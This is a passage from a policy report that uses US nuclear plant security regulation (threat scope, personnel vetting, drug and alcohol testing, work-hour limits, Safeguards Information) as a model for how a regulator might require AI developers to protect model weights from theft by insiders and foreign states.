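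Of the AEC's reasons, its appeal to military tradition applies least well to AI. A Cuban bomber would have had to get past American air defenses to reach Turkey Point, and its government would have risked a war. A hacker working for a foreign government can reach a company's network from an office abroad, with no military force in the way, and countries spy on each other without going to war over it. Foreign states were probably very unlikely to attack reactors, but they are among the most likely attackers that AI rules would need to cover.

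Secrecy is less of an obstacle than it was in 1967, because nuclear regulators have since worked out how to give private companies sensitive details of a threat without publishing them. They do this through Safeguards Information and a few employees with security clearances. An AI regulator could share threat details the same way.

The AEC had a stronger argument about the difficulty of the task. It did not think a reactor could be built to survive "the full range of the modern arsenal". Model theft is a narrower threat than bombing, because the thief has to get a particular large file out, and a developer can keep fewer copies and limit how much data leaves its systems. Even so, a top intelligence service can use software flaws that nobody else has found, tamper with equipment before delivery, or recruit an employee. It is hard to say how much of this a private company can resist.

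### RAND's scale of attackers and security levels

In 2024 RAND, an American research organization, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues. The report identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights and sorts attackers into five classes by the effort they can put into a single operation. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to be likely to stop attackers of the matching class.

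| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Approximate effort behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
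| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Like the 2007 design basis threat, RAND's scale measures what an attacker can do. It also distinguishes a foreign government's routine operations against a developer from its highest-priority ones, which 50.13 treats alike. The highest-priority operations take a much stronger defense. RAND expected SL5, the level meant to stop them, to require years of further investment and probably help from the national security agencies.

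Developers have since used the scale or drawn similar lines of their own. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, recommended RAND levels for models that reach certain dangerous abilities. The highest level it recommended was SL4, for models that could fully automate AI research, and the company stressed that the whole field would have to adopt it. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger security for its Claude Opus 4 model, meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most insiders, and state programs that attack many targets at once. Its policy excluded sophisticated insiders and state programs aimed specifically at Anthropic.

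Anthropic had, in effect, written itself a version of 50.13. Unlike the AEC's rule, this one was set by the company it applied to, which stated it openly. Company policies show what developers were aiming for, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they achieved it.

In 2025, the SL5 Task Force began drafting recommendations for what SL5, the top level, would take in practice. It started early partly because some of the protection has to go into data centers and hardware while companies are still designing them, and most reactor owners missed the chance to do this with their plants.

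### Exempting states

A legislature could copy 50.13 and exempt AI developers from defending against foreign states altogether. The argument for this is that a company cannot keep out a determined intelligence service, and that punishing it for failing would be unfair and would discourage it from reporting the theft. Defending the country against foreign powers is the government's job, and taxpayers fund it to do that. An exemption would also keep costs down for smaller developers, which matters if, like the AEC, one worries about stifling a young industry.

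Suppose, however, that a developer lets an administrator log in with a reused password and no second authentication step. An intruder finds the password in an old leak, logs in and copies the model weights. A year later, investigators trace the intrusion to a foreign intelligence service. Under an exemption for attacks by foreign states, the company broke no rule, even though the attack took little skill. The company would be liable for the same lapse if a criminal gang had used the password.

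The exemption would also give companies a reason to blame a foreign government after every breach, and the evidence needed to check such a claim is often secret. These problems arise because the exemption depends on who the attacker is, an approach the NRC had already moved away from in 2007.

### Requiring companies to resist them

Regulators could instead require developers to stop state thieves as a condition of their license. Only the developer controls its network, its staff and the number of copies of the model weights it keeps, so no government agency can do most of this work for it. A reactor owner can also limit the damage after an attack by cooling the fuel, but a developer cannot get the weights back once someone has copied them. The Commission's "graded reduction in effectiveness" is therefore much less reassuring for AI developers, because a defense that slows a thief helps only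 if someone notices and cuts the connection before the copying is finished.

A legal duty would also deal with the problem Google DeepMind raised. If one developer pays for SL4 and its rivals don't, it will be slower and poorer than they are, and a foreign service can steal from one of them instead. A license condition would make every developer pay for SL4.

If the law required protection against the billion-dollar operations at the top of RAND's scale and no company could provide it, the regulator would have to refuse every license or certify protection it did not believe in. The adequate protection standard would make this choice harder to avoid, because it does not allow cost as an excuse. Some people might welcome the refusal because they think nobody should train a model that cannot be kept from hostile states. That position is coherent, but adopting it means deciding whether to allow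 the technology, and a legislature should make that decision openly instead of leaving it to a security rule.

Companies also lack legal powers that this kind of defense requires. They can't intercept a foreign agency's communications or break into its computers to learn its plans, just as a reactor owner can't buy air defense missiles.

### Dividing the work

The remaining option is to make the company responsible for defending against attacks up to a stated level, and the government responsible for stronger ones. Reactor security already works roughly this way, and its record shows the arrangement's strengths and weaknesses.

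With the plutonium fuel that Duke Energy tested at Catawba, for example, it was always clear who had to protect the material. The Department of Energy transported the assemblies and was legally responsible for them until it handed them over to the company.

Responsibility for aircraft attacks was divided less neatly, with federal agencies in charge of prevention and owners in charge of limiting the damage. In March 2006 the NRC held an exercise with the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI to confirm who would do what. The owners also needed close supervision. NRC inspections in 2002 and 2003 found that plants' plans for coping with large fires and explosions differed significantly, and the agency had to write more detailed guidance.

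Two weaknesses of the reactor rules would probably recur with AI. First, a license binds the company but not the government agencies that are supposed to help it. The Commission acknowledged in 2007 that it could not demand military forces to protect a plant, so owners had no guarantee of the help that the scheme assumed. Second, the government's own people might help an attacker. After 2001, National Guard troops and police stood at the outer boundary or gates of some plants. When a commenter raised this risk, the NRC answered that the troops and police were not the owner's employees, that it had no authority over them, and that their own organizations screened them. It also noted that they had no unescorted access to a plant's protected areas. Government specialists working inside an AI developer's network might need much deeper access.

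Despite these weaknesses, dividing the work between the company and the government is the most defensible choice, provided that the division depends on the attacker's abilities. The line could follow RAND's levels. The company would defend against routine state operations, the SL4 attacker, since a developer with enough money and time can plausibly build that defense. Against the SL5 attacker, the government would have to provide what a company can't get by itself, such as classified warnings, tests by government hackers, checks on employees' foreign ties and equipment that is not on the market. The statute needs to assign each of these tasks to a named agency with a deadline. Otherwise nobody will be able to enforce the government's duty, and the company will be left with one it can't meet.

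## Access authorization: vetting private employees without security clearances

Guards and fences offer little protection against someone who already works at the plant. The design basis threat includes an insider, so a reactor owner has to decide which workers to trust. It does this through access authorization, the initial and ongoing vetting required to enter a plant's protected areas without an escort. The most sensitive parts of those areas, called vital areas, hold the equipment that keeps the reactor safe.

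*Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (10 CFR 73.56) describes the whole vetting program, and 10 CFR 73.57 governs the FBI check within it. The company must have "high assurance" that its workers are trustworthy and reliable. Section 73.56 also covers people who may never enter the plant, if their job lets them harm its safety, security or emergency preparedness "by electronic means, either on site or remotely". The guards and the staff who do the vetting must pass the vetting too.

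### One applicant, step by step

Suppose a reactor owner wants to hire a network administrator who will sometimes work from home. She signs a consent form before the company starts checking her background. She can withdraw her consent later, but that ends her application, and other reactor owners can see that she withdrew.

The company first confirms who she is. It checks that her Social Security number belongs to her and, if she is a foreign national, that her immigration status is what she claims.

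It then checks her last three years of work. For the most recent year, it must question every employer, even one she left after a week. For the two years before that, it needs to contact only the employer she worked for longest in each calendar month. It must also find out what she did during any time she was unemployed. If a former employer does not answer within three business days, the company records this and confirms the job through someone else.

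Next, the company reviews her full credit history, partly to check for identity fraud. It asks people who know her about her reputation, but it may not ask close relatives or anyone she lives with.

She also takes a standardized psychological test. Most applicants are interviewed only if their scores cross thresholds that a psychologist or psychiatrist set in advance. She will be interviewed whatever her scores, because network administrators are among the critical jobs listed in 73.56, along with reactor operators, armed guards and the managers who grant access. Separate rules require a drug and alcohol test.

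The company takes her fingerprints and sends them to the NRC, which passes them on for an FBI check and sends back her criminal record. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for criminal history records checks of individuals granted unescorted access* bars the company from turning her down solely because of an arrest that ended in dismissal or acquittal, or one more than a year old whose outcome is unknown. The company also may not use the record to discriminate by race, religion, national origin, sex or age, or in a way that infringes her First Amendment rights.

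Before she starts, she learns to recognize and report worrying behavior in her coworkers, and passes an exam on it.

A "reviewing official" at the company then weighs all of this. The official can refuse the applicant as soon as something disqualifying turns up, but can't approve her until every check is complete. The regulation has no scoring system and no list of crimes that automatically rule someone out, so an applicant with an old fraud conviction might pass at one company and fail at another.

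### Keeping access and losing it

Her coworkers must now report anything about her behavior that might threaten the plant, and her supervisor reviews her every year. If the police arrest her, she must tell the company promptly, and the reviewing official must reconsider her access on the day the report arrives. The company rechecks her criminal record and credit every three years and repeats the psychological assessment every five. Workers outside the critical jobs have the criminal and credit checks every five years and do not repeat the assessment. If a recheck is late, the company must suspend the worker's access until it is done.

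The company also keeps a list of who may enter each vital area. A manager must reapprove the list at least every 31 days, and only people whose work still requires entry may stay on it.

If the company refuses or revokes a worker's access, it must tell her why, let her add information, and provide an "impartial and independent internal management review". She can ask in writing for the information behind the decision, although the company may remove the names of its sources. If the problem is her FBI record, the company must show it to her before making a final decision. She then has at least ten days to begin a challenge, and the company must wait for the FBI to confirm or correct the record. She stays out of the plant throughout the review, and section 73.56 provides no appeal outside the company.

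Reactor owners share information about refusals. If one owner refuses a worker access, no other owner may let her in, even with an escort, until it has vetted her from the beginning.

### How this differs from a clearance

The NRC writes the criteria, inspects the program and can fine a company that runs it badly, but the company decides whether to grant each worker access. For a security clearance, a federal agency investigates the person and makes the decision. A clearance investigation also examines foreign relatives, contacts and travel, which 73.56 does not cover. A plant employee with an active clearance can skip the fingerprint check.

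Leaving the decision to the company has practical advantages. Plants bring in hundreds of contract workers when they shut down to refuel, and a government investigation of each one could take months. The company also sees its workers every day, unlike a government investigator. But it has a commercial interest in filling those jobs quickly, and it has no access to intelligence about the people it vets.

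For fuel plants with weapons-usable material, an NRC rule reprinted on FindLaw requires the operator to identify every job in which a person could steal the material or commit dangerous sabotage, alone or with the help of someone who lacks government approval. The NRC itself must authorize the people who hold those jobs.

### Section 149 and the FBI's records

Private companies can't normally search the FBI's criminal records. The FBI shares them with police and bodies that a law specifically allows to receive them. An ordinary employer has to buy a background check from a commercial firm, which typically searches court records by name and can miss a conviction under another name or in a county it didn't search.

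Section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act both allows and requires reactor owners to check employees' criminal histories without obtaining security clearances for them. The U.S. Code's *Fingerprinting for criminal history record checks* directs the Commission to require fingerprints from anyone with unescorted access to a reactor or with access to Safeguards Information. The prints go to the Attorney General through the Commission, and the employer pays for the check. Under 10 CFR 73.57, companies may use the results only to decide about access.

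Facilities can use these records only where Congress permits it. According to an NRC letter, section 149 originally covered unescorted access only at facilities licensed under sections 103 and 104b, which are mostly commercial power plants. Congress widened it in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the NRC (2012) then required the same check at research reactors, many of which belong to universities. Section 149 does not cover AI developers, so they would need their own statute before anyone could require or allow them to check staff against FBI records this way.

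### From the 1991 rule to the 2009 revision

The fingerprint rule came first, in March 1987. Four years later the NRC adopted section 73.56, which required a background investigation, a psychological assessment and behavioral observation. Owners had to have their access authorization programs running by April 27, 1992, according to the older text of the Code of Federal Regulations. Each program became part of its plant's physical security plan.

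Three days after the September 11 attacks, and again in October 2001, the NRC told owners to be more alert about whom they let in. In January 2003, it ordered them to tighten their vetting.

The NRC (2009) turned that order into a general rule and extended it to people with electronic access. The rule also required owners to share information with one another and strengthened the psychological assessments and behavioral observation. It introduced the repeat criminal and credit checks, and the five-year psychological reassessment for critical jobs. Before then, a worker could pass once and keep access for years with much less formal rechecking. Owners had until March 31, 2010, to comply.

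### Sharif Mobley and other insiders

That same month, Yemeni authorities arrested Sharif Mobley, an American from New Jersey whom they suspected of belonging to al-Qaeda. They later charged him with murdering a hospital guard while trying to escape. Mobley had worked as a laborer at six American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008.

He mostly carried supplies and helped with maintenance during refueling shutdowns, for a few weeks at a time. ABC7 Chicago's *Al-Qaida suspect from NJ worked at 6 nuke plants* reports that his union's business manager said he had "vital access" at the New Jersey plants, which let him go anywhere in them, although guards stood at the most sensitive places. Security Magazine reported that the NRC's inspector general, who investigated at the request of members of Congress, found that he had unescorted access but could not see Safeguards Information or use the plants'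 computer systems.

Mobley passed every check, and Electricity Forum's *Beef up nuclear employee screening* notes that he was still passing them in 2008, two years after his alleged radicalization. A check of past jobs, debts and convictions can't detect a change in beliefs that left no record.

Mobley's coworkers had a better chance of noticing warning signs. According to a New York Times article relayed by Security Debrief's *Regulators*, the inspector general found that he had told other union members, "We are brothers in the union, but if a holy war comes, look out." The plants trained employees to report suspicious behavior, but a spokesman for New Jersey's governor told ABC13 that Mobley "was never reported to be acting improperly".

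The case is weaker evidence against the program than it first appears. Officials did not believe he had taken part in any security breach at the New Jersey plants, and a remark like that is easier to interpret after an arrest in Yemen than when a coworker hears it at work. But behavioral observation depends on ordinary workers reporting their friends, and it produced no report in this case.

Senator Charles Schumer of New York blamed the NRC for delegating background checks, according to Security Magazine. But a government investigator would probably have seen the same clean record, unless an intelligence agency was already watching the worker. It is more useful to compare the companies' lists of workers with information that only the government holds. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of the Access Authorization Program for Nuclear Power Plants* (2010) recommended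 formal procedures for doing this through the FBI's Terrorist Screening Center, including how often to run the comparison. It also recommended that the NRC get direct access to the industry's shared database of workers, and that training cover behavior associated with terrorist intent. The audit examined the NRC's oversight and did not count how many dangerous people the program stops, which would be hard for any audit to do.

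Known acts of sabotage by insiders at nuclear plants are rare. In 1979 two employees at the Surry plant in Virginia poured a corrosive chemical on new fuel assemblies, and said they wanted to draw attention to problems at the plant. In August 2014 someone drained the oil from the main turbine at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium. The damage kept the reactor shut for months, and investigators suspected an insider. Neither act released radiation. The Surry case is a warning for AI developers, because an employee who leaks a model's weights on principle may have good credit, no criminal record and strong references.

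### The 2026 changes

The June 2026 proposal would relax several parts of the program. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argues that the requirements it would cut are costly and add little security.

| Requirement | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history | At first vetting, then every three or five years | At first vetting only |
| Supervisor's review | Every year for everyone | Every year only for workers whose supervisors rarely deal with them |
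| Criminal record | Rechecked every three or five years | Rechecked less often at companies that join a federal notification service |
| Audits of the company's program | Every 24 months | Every 36 months |
| Audits of contractors' vetting | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
| Vetting records | Kept for five years after access ends | Kept for three years |
| Start of the program at a new plant | Before fuel arrives | Before fuel goes into the reactor |

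The notification service is the proposal's best idea. The FBI's version, called Rap Back, keeps a worker's fingerprints on file and notifies the employer of new criminal activity. Under the current rule, a worker arrested a month after a recheck could hide the arrest for almost five years. With Rap Back, the company would find out without relying on the worker's honesty. Joining would be voluntary, and companies that join could also reapprove their vital area lists less often. Less frequent reapproval is harder to justify, because an FBI alert does not show whether someone still needs access to a vital area.

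Whether to drop the repeat credit checks is harder to judge. In the Commission's experience, they add little, and criminal record updates and observation by coworkers find problems more effectively. That may well be true of sabotage, but debt is a more familiar motive for selling secrets, so an AI regulator worried about theft should not assume that the checks are useless.

The proposal would also remove the specific steps for verifying identity from the regulation and leave some of them in guidance. Months earlier, in Regulatory Issue Summary 2026-01, the NRC had reminded owners that they must confirm a foreign worker's immigration status before granting access. According to the NRC's February notice, companies had pointed out that the federal database for checking immigration status may show that a visitor is not eligible for employment even though the visitor is allowed to conduct business.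 The agency responded by letting companies consider other evidence.

Plants that would no longer need armed guards under the proposal could also skip the psychological assessments and replace formal observation training with brief advice on reporting suspicious behavior. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants* already allows this for some advanced reactors.

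To justify letting companies audit themselves less often, the Commission points to its own inspections as a backstop. But in April 2026 the commissioners agreed to retire the separate inspection procedure for access authorization, along with seven others, and fold their most important parts into two new ones, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC says inspectors will look closely at a sample of each plant's security activities. The agency also has fewer experienced people to check the companies. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that "very senior" people had left and that interns and fellows would replace them, as reported in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* (2026).

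The access changes were still only a proposal in early October 2026.

### Vetting staff who can reach model weights

An AI developer could start by listing the jobs in which one person could steal the weights, as fuel plants do for nuclear material. Job titles would be a poor guide, since the list might include a junior engineer who maintains storage systems but not a famous researcher who only uses the model through a restricted interface. The clause in 73.56 on remote electronic access already defines people by what they can do, and it would need little rewording to cover AI developers.

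Monthly reapproval of access lists is probably the most useful measure to copy. It costs little, reveals nothing about anyone's private life, and leaves fewer people to vet each time it removes someone. Checks on identity, past jobs and references are also easy to defend, especially for remote staff, since American prosecutors have brought cases over North Korean technology workers who used stolen identities to get remote jobs at US companies.

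FBI checks would suit the same staff if Congress passed an equivalent of section 149. The new law should keep the limits in 73.57 on using old arrests and dismissed charges, as well as employees' right to correct their records.

Psychological testing is harder to justify. It requires healthy people to give their employer sensitive information, and it is designed to detect disturbed thinking, which a spy or a principled leaker may not have. The Americans with Disabilities Act also restricts medical examinations of applicants and staff. Such a test makes more sense for someone who can disable a reactor's safety systems in a moment of crisis than for someone who can copy a file. Credit checks are more relevant to theft, but they count against people who are merely poor, and several states restrict employers' use of them.

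Some employees of AI companies believe their employer's products are dangerous, and say so. Under behavioral observation, a manager could report such statements as a sign of unreliability, and the employee would lose access, and in practice the job, while the company reviewed its own decision. The ban in 73.57 on infringing First Amendment rights would not protect the employee, because it applies only to the use of criminal records. The program would have to define reportable behavior narrowly, for example as attempts to get around access controls, and exclude criticism of the company.

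National origin is the most difficult issue. Foreign intelligence services may pressure employees who have family in their countries, and AI developers employ many researchers from abroad. The access authorization rule, 10 CFR 73.56, barely addresses foreign ties, so a company that copied it would miss this risk. A company that tried to fill the gap itself would have little to go on except nationality, and could end up excluding people who have done nothing wrong and breaking discrimination law.

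The fuel plant model would work better here. The company would vet most of its staff, and the government would investigate the few who could take the model weights alone, using intelligence about each person rather than guessing from nationality. These employees would need a right of appeal outside the company. Reactor owners share their access refusals across the industry, and if AI developers did the same, one mistaken refusal could end a career because there are so few frontier developers.

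## Fitness for duty: drug tests, alcohol limits and working hours

A worker who passes every background check can still arrive at the plant drunk, high or exhausted. Part 26 of the NRC's regulations therefore requires reactor owners to run a fitness-for-duty program with drug and alcohol tests, limits on working hours and the same kind of observation by coworkers used for access authorization.

In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because control room operators had been sleeping on the job. The first fitness-for-duty rule came out on June 7, 1989, according to the NRC, but it mainly dealt with drugs and alcohol. A 2008 overhaul added binding limits on working hours, which plants began applying in 2009. A November 2022 rule added MDMA, oxycodone and several similar drugs to the required tests.

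### Who takes the tests, and when

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Fitness for Duty Programs* (2008) covers everyone who may enter a reactor's protected area without an escort. It also covers staff who report to the plant's emergency centers, the people who pick names for testing and collect the samples, and workers who handle or guard weapons-usable material at fuel plants. NRC employees are exempt.

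A company must test these people on five occasions:

- before it grants or restores access;
- at random and without warning;
- for cause, when someone's behavior or condition suggests substance abuse, or the company receives credible information about it;
- after an event, when a worker's mistake may have contributed to a serious injury, a radiation release above legal limits or a substantial loss of safety;
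- as follow-up, to check that someone with a past problem has stayed clean.

The tests look for marijuana, cocaine, opioids, amphetamines, PCP and alcohol. Fentanyl is not on the required list, although a company may add it.

Each year the company must run random tests equal to at least half the number of people in the program. It draws names about once a week, collects samples on nights and weekends too, and immediately returns anyone tested to the pool. A plant with 1,000 people would run 500 tests, but some people would be tested more than once. A given worker therefore has about a 61 percent chance of going a whole year without a test, and about a 37 percent chance of going two years.

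Workers may not drink during a shift or in the five hours before it. A worker fails a breath test at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.04 percent, half the usual limit for driving. The threshold drops to 0.03 percent after an hour at work and 0.02 percent after two, because the body clears alcohol over time and a low reading later in the shift can mean the worker arrived with a higher level. If the company calls in someone who has been drinking off duty, it must check that the person is fit before they start work and may not punish them for the drinking.

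### Results, sanctions and appeals

A physician, called the medical review officer, must review a positive drug result before it counts. A federally certified laboratory first confirms the result with a second analysis, and the physician then talks to the worker and looks for a legitimate medical explanation. Someone who took hydrocodone after dental surgery and has the prescription should end up with a negative result. A worker who disputes the finding can ask a second laboratory to test the sample.

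A worker loses access for at least 14 days after a first confirmed positive test and for at least five years after a second. Drinking or using drugs inside a protected area also leads to a ban of at least five years. Cheating on a test leads to a permanent ban, and refusing to take one counts as cheating.

The company must tell the worker the grounds for its decision and let the worker respond. Someone from outside the testing program must review the case, but the reviewer can be a manager at the same company. Part 26 provides no appeal to the NRC.

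*Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026) describes a licensed reactor operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee who tested positive for cocaine in a random test on July 17, 2025. Nobody had reported him, and no supervisor had identified a reason to test him. His result was well above the cutoff, but the laboratory did not report it until July 28, and he performed licensed duties in the meantime. He tested positive again two months later, when he took another test to regain access.

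### One week against the hour limits

The limits on working hours apply to fewer people than the drug tests do. The limits cover operators, guards, fire brigade members, some radiation and chemistry staff, and workers who maintain equipment that matters to safety.

Suppose a guard works from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday. On Wednesday a colleague falls ill, and her supervisor asks her to stay until 10 p.m. and to work another twelve-hour shift on Saturday.

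| Limit | Planned week | With the overtime |
|---|---|---|
| At most 16 hours in any 24 | 12 | 16 |
| At most 26 hours in any 48 | 24 | 28 (violation) |
| At most 72 hours in any 7 days | 60 | 76 (violation) |
| At least 10 hours off between shifts | 12 | 8 (violation) |
| At least one 34-hour break in any 9 days | 60 | 36 |

A sixteen-hour Wednesday would be legal on its own, but not between two twelve-hour days. At most, she could stay until 8 p.m. on Wednesday and work ten hours on Saturday, which would bring her week to exactly 72 hours.

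She could not work 72 hours every week. The company must either give her a minimum number of days off, which averages three a week for guards on twelve-hour shifts, or keep her average at or below 54 hours a week over a period of up to six weeks. If it uses a six-week period, a 72-hour week means she can average only about 50 hours in the other five weeks.

A manager can waive these limits to prevent or deal with a threat to the plant's safety or security. A trained supervisor must first assess the worker face to face.

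### How many workers fail

In 2025, according to Moltzen, 1,174 workers failed drug or alcohol tests, the highest number in five years, and companies caught a record 293 people trying to cheat. The number of tests changes from year to year, so these counts alone don't show whether the failure rate rose. In 2017, 1,143 of 148,357 people industry-wide, or 0.77 percent, tested positive or refused a test, according to draft NRC figures published by SAMHSA (2018), the federal agency for substance abuse and mental health. If the number of people tested has not changed much, the rate for 2025 is probably similar.

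Reactor owners' own employees violate fitness-for-duty rules much less often than contractors. Draft figures for 2017 in a second SAMHSA document show 111 violators among 46,428 employees, or about 0.24 percent, which implies a rate of about 1 percent for everyone else.

Other industries have much higher rates. Carrier Management (2026) reports, using data from the testing company Quest Diagnostics, that 5.3 percent of drug tests in professional and technical services were positive. The comparison is rough because the tests and cutoffs differ, but AI developers are closer to that sector than to nuclear plants.

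Cheating makes these numbers less certain. According to the NRC, it accounted for 187 of 1,133 violations in 2014 and now accounts for 25 to 30 percent of drug-testing violations each year. Usually the worker hands over urine that is not their own. In at least 60 percent of attempts over several years, nobody tested a specimen, so the companies do not know what the worker was hiding.

### Why courts allowed the tests

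The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government and does not normally apply to private employers. In March 1989, less than three months before the NRC issued its first fitness-for-duty rule, the Supreme Court decided two cases that settled how the amendment applies to drug tests the government orders.

*Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* concerned federal rules that required railroads to test crews after serious accidents. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even though private railroads collected the samples, because the government had done so much to bring about the tests. It also held that the tests required neither a warrant nor suspicion of a particular worker, because they served a safety purpose separate from ordinary law enforcement and the crews did work in which "even a momentary lapse of attention can have disastrous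 consequences". The workers could also expect less privacy because they had chosen an industry that the government regulated heavily for safety. The Court compared them to people with routine access to nuclear plants, who could likewise do great harm before a supervisor noticed anything wrong.

In *Treasury Employees v. Von Raab*, the Court narrowly upheld drug tests for customs staff seeking jobs that involved intercepting drugs or carrying guns. It worried partly that officers who used drugs might take bribes or sympathize with smugglers. The Court would not approve tests for everyone who handled "classified" material and sent that question back to the lower court, because the Customs Service's list seemed to include baggage clerks and messengers.

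Neither case involved random testing. The Ninth Circuit extended the reasoning to random tests of airline staff in 1990 and of nuclear plant workers in *IBEW Local 1245 v. NRC* in 1992. The union represented clerical, warehouse and maintenance workers at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, and its best argument was that they did not operate the reactor. The court upheld the rule because the workers had unescorted access to areas where one person's error or misconduct could contribute to a disaster, and because they already accepted searches and background checks as a condition of entry.

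The NRC's limits on testing also make the program easier to defend in court. A company may not run DNA or other medical tests on a sample without the worker's written permission, and random selection makes it hard for a hostile supervisor to single someone out.

### The June 2026 changes

The June 2026 proposal would cut the random testing rate from 50 to 25 percent a year for most of the owners' own employees. The rate would stay at 50 percent for operators, guards, testing staff, contractors, and supervisors who direct safety or security work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases the cut on about 35 years of test results, in which contractors tested positive two to three times as often as employees.

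For workers tested at the lower rate, the chance of avoiding a test for two years would rise from about 37 percent to 61 percent. Random tests are also the main way companies catch violations by their own employees. In draft 2018 figures (SAMHSA, 2019), they accounted for 46.5 percent of employee violations and 14.3 percent of contractor violations, since most contractors who fail do so before they get access. Random tests caught about fifty employees a year in 2017 and 2018, so halving the tests might miss up to about twenty-five a year. The proposal would save an estimated 12,600 tests a year.

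That is a modest loss, but it doesn't count the effect on deterrence. The low positive rate comes from a workforce that has always faced frequent random tests. New York State objected that the NRC had not provided a substantive analysis to support the cut. An obvious first step would be to compare the years before and after 1994, when the NRC halved the rate from 100 percent. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, whose California local brought the 1992 case against random testing, has also criticized the proposed changes.

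The case for oral-fluid tests is stronger. At present a company can use them only when it must watch the worker give the sample, for example because it suspects cheating. The proposal would allow them on all five occasions. Being watched while using a mouth swab is also less undignified for the worker than being watched while urinating. Saliva generally reveals drug use over a shorter period than urine does, so it is a better guide to whether someone is fit to work today than to whether they used marijuana two weeks ago.

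The proposal would also end companies' annual reports to the NRC on fatigue, including waivers of the hour limits. The NRC says that waivers have become rarer and that companies would still keep the records for inspectors. But it would lose a routine way of noticing when one plant relies on waivers far more than others do.

During storms, epidemics and similar events that keep staff on site, companies could use looser limits on working hours for up to 60 days without asking permission first. This is modeled on COVID-19 exemptions that allowed up to 86 hours of work in seven days.

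Some changes would make the program stricter. A worker who admits taking someone else's prescription drug would have a confirmed positive test even without clinical signs of abuse. Small plants would have to pool their workers with those of other companies for testing, because staff at a site with few employees could otherwise guess when a test was due.

A separate proposal from May 2026 would let some owners of very small reactors design their own fitness programs, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Owners would have to show that a credible operator or maintenance error could not expose anyone to more than 1 rem of radiation. This would tie the burden of the program to the harm a worker could do, which would be a sensible principle for AI as well.

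### What the program would do at an AI developer

Most engineers at an AI developer are unlikely to cause a disaster by coming to work impaired, because colleagues review their code and automated tests catch many of the remaining mistakes. The main exceptions are the staff who watch the network for intruders, since a missed alarm could let someone copy the weights, and those who supervise tests of a model's dangerous abilities, since they may have to cut it off quickly.

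Exhaustion is probably a bigger problem than drugs for these people, so limits on working hours would suit them well. The Fourth Amendment cases would not prevent such limits, because limiting shifts is not a search. A regulator could apply the 10-hour break and the 72-hour week almost unchanged to staff on shift, while leaving researchers free to work late on a paper.

Drug tests are a poor defense against coercion. A foreign intelligence service might blackmail an employee over drug use, but it might equally use debts, an affair or relatives abroad. The threat of dismissal also gives drug users another reason to hide their use. Part 26's employee assistance programs are a better tool, because they offer confidential counseling and normally do not tell the employer who has asked for help. An AI developer could extend that help to employees who think someone is pressuring them.

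The tests are weaker still as evidence of loyalty. Part 26 is meant to show that workers are trustworthy "as demonstrated by the avoidance of substance abuse", but a spy or a principled leaker can be sober. The tests would also catch people who use marijuana at home, which is legal under state law in California, where several leading developers are based. California also limits when employers can punish workers for traces of past marijuana use, although it allows tests that federal law requires. A federal mandate could therefore drive away good staff without making theft much less likely.

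If Congress did order drug tests, the constitutional reasoning would apply to only a few roles. Armed guards at a data center are the easiest case, because in *Von Raab* the Supreme Court upheld tests for customs officers who carried guns. Staff who control an emergency shutdown are the next easiest, if the government could show that a brief lapse might cause serious harm before anyone else could step in.

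Drug testing would be harder to justify for people who can copy the weights. In *Von Raab*, the Supreme Court accepted that the government may test people who handle truly sensitive information. In *Harmon v. Thornburgh* (1989), the D.C. Circuit allowed random tests of Justice Department employees with top secret clearances, but not of the department's criminal prosecutors as a group. Weights are not normally classified, so the government would have to prove that stealing them would do comparable damage. It would also have to explain why drug use makes theft more likely. Testing a short list of people with direct access would be much easier to defend than testing a whole engineering department.

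The precedents offer little support for testing everyone else, including most researchers. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down Georgia's drug tests for candidates for state office because the state had shown no real danger that would justify them. AI employees also have not joined an industry with a long history of intrusive safety rules, as railroad and reactor workers had. A licensing law might change how much privacy they can expect over time, but Congress could not create that history just by passing the law that requires the tests.

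## Protecting secrets and computers without security clearances

Besides screening workers with background checks and drug tests, a reactor owner must protect the documents that describe the plant's defenses and the computers that help run the reactor. Separate NRC rules cover the documents and the computers, and neither set requires ordinary plant staff to hold a security clearance.

### What counts as Safeguards Information

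Congress created the category of Safeguards Information in 1980 by adding section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act. The section directs the Commission to prohibit unauthorized disclosure of a licensee's detailed security measures, its procedures for keeping track of nuclear material, and the location of equipment vital to a plant's safety. The Commission may restrict these details only if it can reasonably expect disclosure to do serious harm by making theft or sabotage significantly more likely.

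The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information* lists what counts as safeguards information. The list includes a plant's full security plan, the layout of its alarms, guard patrol routes, lock combinations, and the number and weapons of its responders. It also includes parts of inspection reports that reveal a weakness the owner has not fixed. An authorized person, often at the company, decides that a document qualifies and puts their name on its first page.

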